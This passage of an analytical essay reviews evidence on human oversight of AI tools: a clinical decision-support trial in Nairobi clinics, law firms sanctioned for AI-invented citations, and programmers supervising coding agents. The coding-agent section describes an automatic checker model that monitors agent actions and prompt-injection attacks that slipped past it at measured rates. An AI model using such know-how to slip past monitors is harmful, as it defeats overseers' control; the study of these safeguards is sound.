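Coaching also revealed that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert arrived too late to act on. This problem had little to do with trust, and more training on the tool's accuracy would not have solved it. Penda asked the clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

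| Measure | First month, training only | 1 March to 18 April, with active management |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, clinicians without it | 35–40% at the start | about 40% |
| Fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (95% CI) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Fewer treatment errors with the tool (95% CI) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

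The error figures come from 108 physicians who rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the second period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, so clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error prevented, though the tool also prevented other errors in that time.

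Management did not work for every clinician. The best tenth went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, but the clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged. A chain-wide average of 20% would not have revealed this group, whose patients had the most to gain.

### Did the management cause the improvement?

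Penda assigned the tool at random but not the management programme, which every clinician with the tool received from March. In the first month, the software was slow and its red alerts did not always appear. Around the time the programme began, Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and removed alerts that made no sense locally, such as warnings about blood pressure missing from a child's record. Clinicians also had a month's practice by then. Part of the improvement may have come from alerts that clinicians could see and believe, rather than from the management programme.

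The difference in errors between the two periods is also less certain than it looks in the table. Korom and colleagues call the later effect significantly greater, but the confidence intervals overlap. By a rough calculation from those intervals, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time for treatment errors and 18% for diagnostic errors if the tool's effect had not changed. The fall in visits left in red, which was the figure managers were coaching people on, is much clearer.

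OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind ratings limit how much these interests could have influenced the main comparison. They offer less protection for the claim that active management was essential, because that claim is based on a before-and-after comparison.

Penda could have tested that claim by coaching only half of the clinicians who had the tool. Because colleagues in the same clinic talk to each other, assigning coaching by clinic would have been better, though 15 clinics are few for such a trial. Even so, the evidence favours follow-up coaching for a manager deciding what to do next month. After training alone, clinicians addressed the problems flagged by alerts little more often than colleagues who never saw the alerts, and coaching is cheap compared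 with building the software.

The first month also shows how neglecting alerts could harm patients. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is not known whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which alerts hidden from the clinician had recommended closer examination of the heart and lungs.

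### A trial of patient outcomes

The 2025 study found no significant difference in how patients felt. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Patients' reports may not be a reliable measure of quality here. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

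Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a larger trial of patient outcomes in the same clinic chain, randomising 103 clinical officers and enrolling 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Researchers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases were treatment failures. Treatment failures included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death.

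Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This difference was not statistically significant.

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions if officers with the tool saw more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. Suppose there are only two clinics, with these invented numbers:

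| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| High-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most patients in the tool group attended the high-risk clinic. Adjusting for clinic avoids this by comparing patients who attended the same clinic.

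The real trial was uneven in this way. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Patients went to whichever officer was on duty, so randomising officers did not balance the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is likely but not proven. They estimate that the tool helped at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their model pulls the estimates for individual clinics towards the average, so the 14 results are not independent.

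The interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to detect a much smaller reduction. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to find a meaningful difference. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement.

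Physicians who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan when the officer had the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But the tool made no clear difference to whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to feverish patients, or to how they managed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

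The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it does not show what AI Consult achieves with Penda's full management programme. It began in the same clinic chain four days after the earlier study ended, so some of its officers had probably already used the tool and received coaching. If any of them were in the control group, what they had learned would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

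### A thousand red alerts

The most direct evidence on reliance comes from 1,000 red alerts that the trial's physicians reviewed. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Officers followed it fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified.

The counts in Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram show how officers responded to good and bad advice:

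| Physicians' rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

This is under-reliance, since officers followed the advice in full in only 15 of the 716 decisions that the physicians considered unjustified. They followed part of it in 487 and refused it outright in 214. An officer who orders the recommended test but keeps the original prescription has used the tool, though less than the physicians wanted. The 71.6% figure therefore overstates how often officers ignored the tool.

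Some refusals may also have had reasons that the reviewers could not see. Clinicians in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts when they prescribed injections to patients who were vomiting and could not keep tablets down, even when this was recorded in the notes. The reviewers worked from records, while the officer had met the patient and may have known what the patient could afford or would agree to.

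Officers were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, rejecting 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, but they followed each kind in full about equally often. These percentages are rough because there were only 42 unsafe alerts, but they give little support to the idea that a human in the loop reliably filters out a model's mistakes.

Clinicians thought well of AI Consult, so a poor opinion of it did not cause the low use. In the 2025 study, 94.5% of their ratings of its responses were positive, and all 36 who answered a survey question about the tool said it improved their care. As in Skitka's experiment, asking people what they thought of the tool would not have revealed the problem.

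### Does rewarding compliance breed over-reliance?

Penda rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, and its measure, the left-in-red rate, counts a justified refusal as a failure. A clinician could lower the rate and improve their ranking by fixing a real problem, accepting wrong advice or rewording the notes until the alert clears. The possibility that clinicians will accept wrong advice is a serious worry, given that trained doctors in Lahore did much worse when their AI's advice contained errors.

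Evidence from the first version of AI Consult seems to confirm this, as clinicians appeared far more willing to take its bad advice than its good advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and the final notes included at least part of that advice in 67 of them (58%). The clinicians' first drafts contained a risk to the patient in 547 visits, and the tool led to a full or partial correction in 118 of them (22%).

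But clinicians could produce much of that pattern just by leaving their notes unchanged. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious harmful outputs, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing therefore appears to have followed harmful advice in those cases, and to have ignored helpful advice when the model suggests a correction. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of the visits, so inertia may explain more of the difference than gullibility.

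If managers had persuaded officers to act on all 1,000 red alerts, officers would have followed 206 more pieces of safe advice and 17 more pieces of unsafe advice. By this rough estimate, such pressure would do net harm only if an average piece of unsafe advice hurt patients about 12 times as much as an average piece of safe advice helped them. Rewarding compliance therefore seems a reasonable risk for alerts of this quality. A new model or a lower threshold for red alerts could change the balance, so a deployer would need to repeat the review after each change.

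The estimate assumes that advice which looks right on paper helps the patient, and a study in Nigeria casts doubt on that. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient and then revised it after comments from a language model. A physician examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

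In that study, the model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's plan as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of them and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Rewarding them for compliance would have produced more changes but few benefits. The Nigerian workers had different training, a different tool and no coaching, and their plans never determined anyone's treatment, so the result may not carry over to Nairobi. But the error ratings in both Penda studies also came from people reading notes, so the Nigerian result may help explain why Penda's records improved more clearly than its patients' health.

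Korom and colleagues estimated a 13% reduction in treatment errors when physicians rated the notes, and about 20% when two language models did. They mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians whose notes a model checks all day may learn to write notes that models rate highly. But the physicians also found fewer errors, so better-worded notes are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

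Clinicians may also come to rely on a green result instead of thinking for themselves. In the 2025 study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the model's last check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 34% of those where its last check of the treatment was green. Physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the exact rates are uncertain, but green clearly did not guarantee sound care. Penda's measure counts a visit that ends in green as a success, so it gives clinicians no reason to look for these errors. If over-reliance develops, it may appear first as omission errors in green visits, which neither the left-in-red rate nor a review of red alerts can detect.

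So far, clinicians seem to have learned from the tool. Over 11 weeks, the share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Deskilling should have had the opposite effect, because clinicians who relied on the model to catch mistakes would have written more careless first drafts. None of the Penda studies tested how clinicians worked after losing the tool, and Obong’o and colleagues note that they did not examine dependence.

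A deployer can keep the coaching and change what it rewards. Senior clinicians could review a random sample of each clinician's red alerts, give credit for good decisions to reject an alert as well as for good corrections, and check some green visits for missed problems. With 100 clinicians and ten alerts each per quarter, they would review 1,000 alerts, as many as the trial's panel did. At five minutes an alert, that would take about 83 hours a quarter, plus time for the green visits. Penda already has most of the data needed, because its system stores the clinician's notes, the model's response and the final record for every visit.

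## Law firms and offices: written AI policies and what staff do

Penda coached its clinicians and tracked what they did with each alert. Many offices rely instead on a written policy, which is cheaper. It tells staff when they may use AI and requires them to check its output. Outsiders can rarely see how such policies work, but a law firm whose AI errors reach a court often has to explain its rules in public.

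### Butler Snow's rules

In May 2025, lawyers at Butler Snow, a large American firm, filed two motions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. They were defending Jefferson Dunn, the state's former prisons commissioner, against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. Johnson's lawyers looked up the cases cited in the motions and found five false citations, which ChatGPT had made up. The court's *Sanctions Order* (2025), which Judge Anna Manasco issued that July in *Johnson v. Dunn*, describes how this happened.

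Butler Snow had been warning its lawyers for almost two years. In June 2023 its general counsel told them by email that a language model's output could look perfectly researched yet be wholly inaccurate. The email required them to get written permission from their practice group leader, the partner in charge of their team, before using such a tool for research, and to check every result by traditional methods.

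In January 2025 the firm gave its lawyers CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, and told them to verify everything it produced before filing. A committee was drafting a fuller policy, and some of the firm's lawyers had published articles on the dangers of AI in legal work.

### Three lawyers and no check

William Cranford drafted both motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner and the team's deputy leader, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two arguments and added the cases without looking any up. Cranford corrected the typing errors, signed the motions and filed them. William Lunsford, the team's leader, did not read the first motion and took about fifteen minutes to scan the second and reply that he had no changes.

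Cranford did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added. Lunsford expected whoever added a citation to have verified it, and read the second motion less carefully because Reeves had already reviewed it. Reeves had not checked the citations either. If three people each catch 90% of false citations and work independently, one in 1,000 gets past them all, but if two of them skip the check because they trust the third, one in ten gets through.

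The team had little reason from experience to doubt this arrangement. After the false citations came to light, Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases in which the lawyers involved had appeared since April 2023. Morgan Lewis found no other invented citations. The lawyers had apparently trusted a colleague's citations for two years without this problem, much as Vasquez had looked away from the road on her earlier loop without trouble.

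The permission rule also misled managers about how much the team used AI. Lunsford had never received a request to use ChatGPT and did not know of any lawyer relying on AI for court filings. But Reeves had moved from asking ChatGPT about diets, family trips and colleges to using it for background research on witnesses and prison policies. People who ignore a permission rule leave no record of it, so a manager who receives no requests can easily assume that no one is using AI.

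Reeves admitted knowing the rule, so another reminder of it would have taught him nothing new.

### Penalties for the lawyers, none for the firm

Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The three lawyers also had to send the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. Other courts had mostly imposed fines of a few thousand dollars or less. Manasco wrote that the number of such cases showed that fines and embarrassment did not deter lawyers.

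Butler Snow pointed out that real decisions supported the same legal arguments. Manasco called this "pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty, because doing so would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusion to use AI without checking.

The firm received no penalty. Manasco found that it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct and had responded seriously. Her decision also depended on a gap in Rule 11, which governs what lawyers certify when they sign a filing. The rule normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but it does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence before trial, and both filings were such motions. Manasco therefore had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something close to it.

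In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware judge also declined to sanction a firm under Rule 11. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief containing invented quotations. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had used an AI search tool that the firm was testing but had not approved for general use. A junior lawyer and a paralegal were responsible for checking the citations, and Rollo did not verify them himself before filing.

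The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The judge treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances that relieved the firm of joint responsibility, and ordered Rollo to pay $2,500. She saw no point in ordering more training for Rollo, who had taken several courses and led the firm's own.

These rulings give firms more reason to write policies and run courses than to check whether anyone follows the rules. Butler Snow's written policy required verification, but Manasco found that Lunsford never required it of the team. In practice, the people drafting motions followed the team's routine. A court could ask a firm for evidence that it had tested compliance, such as audit results, before giving it credit for its rules.

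### Sullivan & Cromwell's two failed checks

Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, had stricter controls on access to AI. It described them in an 18 April letter of apology to a New York bankruptcy judge (*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026). Nine days earlier, the firm had filed an emergency motion with errors that included AI hallucinations (false material that a model presents as fact).

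The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks and verifies completion. The course teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and covers what happened to lawyers who did not. The office manual requires them to check every answer and citation independently.

Whoever used the AI did not follow the rule to verify its output. The firm also has a general review of legal citations, which applies whether or not anyone used AI, but the reviewers missed the invented citations. The letter does not explain why, and Insurance Journal (2026) notes that it does not name the AI program.

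The general review's failure is the more worrying of the two, because that check does not depend on a lawyer admitting to using AI. It also missed errors that the firm attributes at least partly to people. The letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion, and mistakes in other filings that the firm believes had nothing to do with AI. The review apparently let ordinary mistakes through, so a stronger warning about hallucinations would have fixed only part of the problem.

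Sullivan & Cromwell learned of the errors from Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented companies opposing the motion. Boies Schiller had apologised earlier in the year for failing to catch a co-counsel's AI errors in a case against Amazon, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Glenn still granted the corrected motion in the *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*.

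In the Alabama, New York and Delaware cases, the opposing side found the errors. Opponents look harder than colleagues because they gain from finding a mistake. No opposing lawyer checks a sales forecast or a report to the board, so similar errors in ordinary office work may never be noticed.

### More than 2,300 court cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the total at about 712.

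The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall may disappear as more cases are added to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. That is over 200 more than the database held last December, so the extra cases must have been added late, and some recent cases may be too.

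Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many of these people had no employer to set a policy. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

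Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many errors went unnoticed, so the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate. It also cannot show how well policies work, because a firm whose policy stopped a false citation does not appear in it. The Butler Snow and Sullivan & Cromwell cases show that a written policy can fail, but not how many errors such policies prevent. Similarly, the second Lahore trial could not show how well the course worked, because all of its doctors had taken it.

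### What workers say they do

In late 2024 and early 2025, the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They asked employees in many industries about their use of AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues report the results in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| What employees reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They had received training in AI | 47% |
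| Their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI | 40% |
| They had used AI in ways that broke company policy | almost half |
| They had relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% |
| They had made mistakes at work because of AI | 56% |
| They had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own | 57% |

Unapproved use, sometimes called shadow AI, is therefore common. It includes using a banned tool, as Reeves did, and putting confidential material into a permitted one. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who violated department policy by uploading documents covered by a court's protective order to a public AI platform.

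These figures are all self-reported, and people may under-report conduct that could get them fired. Others may not know what their employer's policy forbids. It is also hard to tell from the figures how often the conduct happens or how much it matters. Someone who once accepted an AI's wording for a lunch invitation counts as having relied on unevaluated output, just like someone who sends clients unread AI-drafted contracts every day.

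The survey was also cross-sectional (it questioned people at one point in time), so it cannot show whether a policy or a course changed anyone's behaviour. Suppose trained workers reported more mistakes than untrained ones. The training might have made them overconfident, or better at noticing mistakes. They might also use AI more, or their employers might have introduced training after a run of errors. To separate these explanations, an employer would have to follow the same people over time, and preferably choose at random who takes the course first.

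The answers are also about two years old, and the tools and the amount of training have changed since. KPMG advises companies on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the survey suggests that Reeves is not a rare exception.

### Encouragement and use in Denmark

Employers can do a great deal to get staff to use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including law, accounting and office administration, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% of workers had used chatbots, compared with 47% elsewhere.

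Employers may have been more likely to encourage chatbot use where chatbots are more useful, which could explain part of that gap. Even so, given the 47% figure, an employer that has not encouraged AI, perhaps because it has not yet decided what to allow, should assume that many of its staff use it anyway.

Workers also reported more benefit from chatbots where employers encouraged using them. But the average time saving was only about 3% of working hours, roughly an hour in a 37-hour week, and the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. They did not have experts grade the work, so the study cannot show whether encouragement improved or worsened its quality.

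There are good reasons to expect use to grow faster than care. A manager can count log-ins easily but needs someone to reread documents to find out who checked them. Courses often teach people how to write prompts, which makes the tool more attractive, while thorough checking uses up some of the time that the tool saves. Even if training makes each user more careful, the amount of unchecked work can still rise:

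**share of staff relying on unchecked output = share who use AI × share of users who do not check it**

As a rough illustration, the Danish figures for use can be combined with the Melbourne survey's 66% of users who don't check AI output, although the two studies covered different people. At 47% use, about 31 in every 100 workers would be relying on unchecked output, and at 83% use, about 55 would. To bring the number back to 31, the employer would have to cut the share of users who don't check from 66% to about 37%. A course that cut it to 50% would still leave more workers relying on unchecked output than at 47% use.

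That may be acceptable if most of the work is low-risk. An employer could also encourage AI for first drafts and internal notes while controlling anything that goes to a court, a client or a regulator. The Danish figures give little reason to think that saying nothing about AI will keep it out of such documents.

### Checking documents before they leave

Butler Snow told the court that it would require someone to confirm, before filing, that every citation in a court document exists, is accurate and is relevant, whatever its source. Junior lawyers who sign a filing have to verify it even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. This covers a gap in the old rules, because the check no longer depends on anyone disclosing that they used AI.

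Checking every citation in a filing takes a moderate amount of time. The filings that Morgan Lewis reviewed had about seven citations each, so a full check would take about 35 minutes, assuming five minutes per citation. Lawyers should already have been doing most of this work.

Checking a random sample of filings would take less work but would often miss errors this rare. If two of 330 filings contained invented citations, an auditor who picked 50 at random would have about a 28% chance of picking at least one of them. Sampling works better for measuring common habits, such as whether anyone opened the cited cases.

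A program can quickly check whether a case exists, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that detects hallucinations. Checking whether a case supports the argument is harder. The cases cited in the Delaware brief were real, but the brief contained invented quotations and inaccurate descriptions. Rollo's first correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations and left the inaccurate descriptions in place, so someone still had to read the decisions.

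A firm also needs to know whether its reviewers actually check drafts, since Sullivan & Cromwell had a review process and it failed. Managers could occasionally plant a false citation in an internal draft and remove it before filing. Other offices could do the same with an invented figure in a draft report. Managers could then base coaching on the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which they cannot learn from a list of who has completed the training.

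## AI coding agents: how supervision changes with experience

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. Given a goal, such as fixing a bug, it opens the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to choose its next step. The programmer using it can step in while it works, unlike a law firm's reviewers, who see a document after somebody has drafted it.

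Most published figures on how people supervise these agents come from Anthropic and concern its own agent, Claude Code. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, so they can form supervision habits within weeks.

### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

The most cautious way to supervise an agent is to require the programmer's approval before it runs any command or changes any file. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. Approval can prevent harm, but a long task may produce hundreds of requests.

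A programmer can instead let the agent run and interrupt it if something looks wrong. This resembles Vasquez's job in the Uber test car, although a bad edit usually does no harm until someone uses the software.

The programmer can also leave the agent alone and review the finished changes before adding them to the shared code. This takes the least attention while the agent works, but the review comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in an afternoon would take about four irreversible ones.

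### How habits change over hundreds of sessions

The same study compared Claude Code users who had different amounts of experience. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
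| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### Complacency or a better use of attention?

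These figures could reflect growing complacency. Each harmless request makes the next one seem less worth reading, which is the first of the Berlin group's feedback loops, and eventually the user switches the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Oversight also seems to be lower on harder tasks. In agents that other companies built with Claude, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

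Anthropic prefers a more favourable reading, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. They interrupt the agent more often than new users do, whereas they would be expected to interrupt less if they had stopped paying attention. They may also have good reason to trust the agent. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

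The 97% approval rate is consistent with both readings. If two requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only those two approves 99.8% of requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. The 3% that users refuse may mostly be commands they found unnecessary.

The increase in interruptions is also hard to interpret. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and have little need to interrupt, so interruptions should become more common as automatic approval spreads, even if nobody watches more closely. This probably does not explain the whole increase. Automatic approval grew from 20% to 40% of sessions. For that growth alone to explain the increase, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in the others, assuming both kinds have similar numbers of turns. Experienced users may also have been different from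 the start, because people who distrusted the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

To tell whether users are becoming complacent or have found a better way to supervise, Anthropic would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes they stop, the catch rate in the formula for undetected errors. If users are becoming complacent, their catch rate should fall with experience, and their interruptions should have little to do with whether the agent has just made a mistake. If they have found a better method, their catch rate should hold steady or rise, especially for serious mistakes. Researchers would have to follow the same people over months to measure this change.

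### A planted dangerous command

Organizations can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

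The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through more requests may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic ran the same commands past an automatic checker, a model that reviews each action in place of the user. It blocks actions that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own systems. The published totals give this breakdown:

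| | Checker blocked the command | Checker let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The checker caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. In this experiment, also asking the testers to approve whatever the checker let through would have caught only six more.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in reducing interruptions, because customers who face fewer of them can use more of its product. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing at stake, so programmers protecting their own company's database may catch more. But even triple the testers' catch rate would be less than half the checker's.

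The experiment is strong evidence against relying on people to approve each action, and it suggests that experienced users who turn off approval requests give up only a weak safeguard. It does not show that watching the agent and interrupting it works, because the testers weren't asked to supervise that way.

People pay more attention to bigger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections may be about taste or priorities rather than danger, but they show that users read the plan. A deployer could therefore ask its programmers to make a few important decisions instead of hundreds of minor ones.

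### Handing approval to a checker

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Companies on its enterprise plan could choose it for all their staff or turn it off. Managers could now use a setting to control supervision that had depended on each programmer's habits.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. This comparison supports the experiment's findings only weakly, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and it excludes unflagged sessions.

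The developer Simon Willison agrees that the checker is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models with the checker on. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found more weaknesses by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, it missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%.

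If the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the doubtful cases after going hours without reading any requests, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The checker also moves work to the end of the process, when someone has to review the finished changes. Anthropic says business customers who use the checker submit about 25% more sets of finished changes, though busier programmers may be more likely to adopt it. Reviewers need to be able to read code and find what is wrong with it.

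### Learning a library with and without AI

Programmers may never acquire that ability if an AI writes their code while they are learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill while using AI, whereas the Polish colonoscopy study examined whether experienced doctors lose an old one.

The study included 52 programmers who used Python, a common programming language, at least once a week. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The quiz covered the ideas behind Trio,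 reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining errors).

According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points, which is closer to 15% of the total than 17%, but either is a substantial loss. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 participants without AI did not.

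Shen and Tamkin think that the group without AI learned more because it made more mistakes. Its median participant ran into three errors and had to work out each one, compared with one error in the AI group. The Berlin experiments had a similar result for exposure to failures in training, except that here the learners caused the failures themselves.

Some people learned well with AI. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they used the assistant:

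| Habit | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
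| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Handing everything to the AI saved only two and a half minutes compared with asking it about concepts, and repeatedly asking it for fixes was the slowest method.

The researchers didn't assign these habits at random, so the habits may not have caused the scores. A programmer who already understands related ideas can ask better questions and will also do better on the quiz. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The evidence for the overall effect of having AI is stronger because the researchers assigned access to it at random.

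The trial measured what participants had learned minutes after a task of about half an hour, and none of them had a job that depended on it. It cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did, because agents require even less of the user, but the two researchers did not test an agent.

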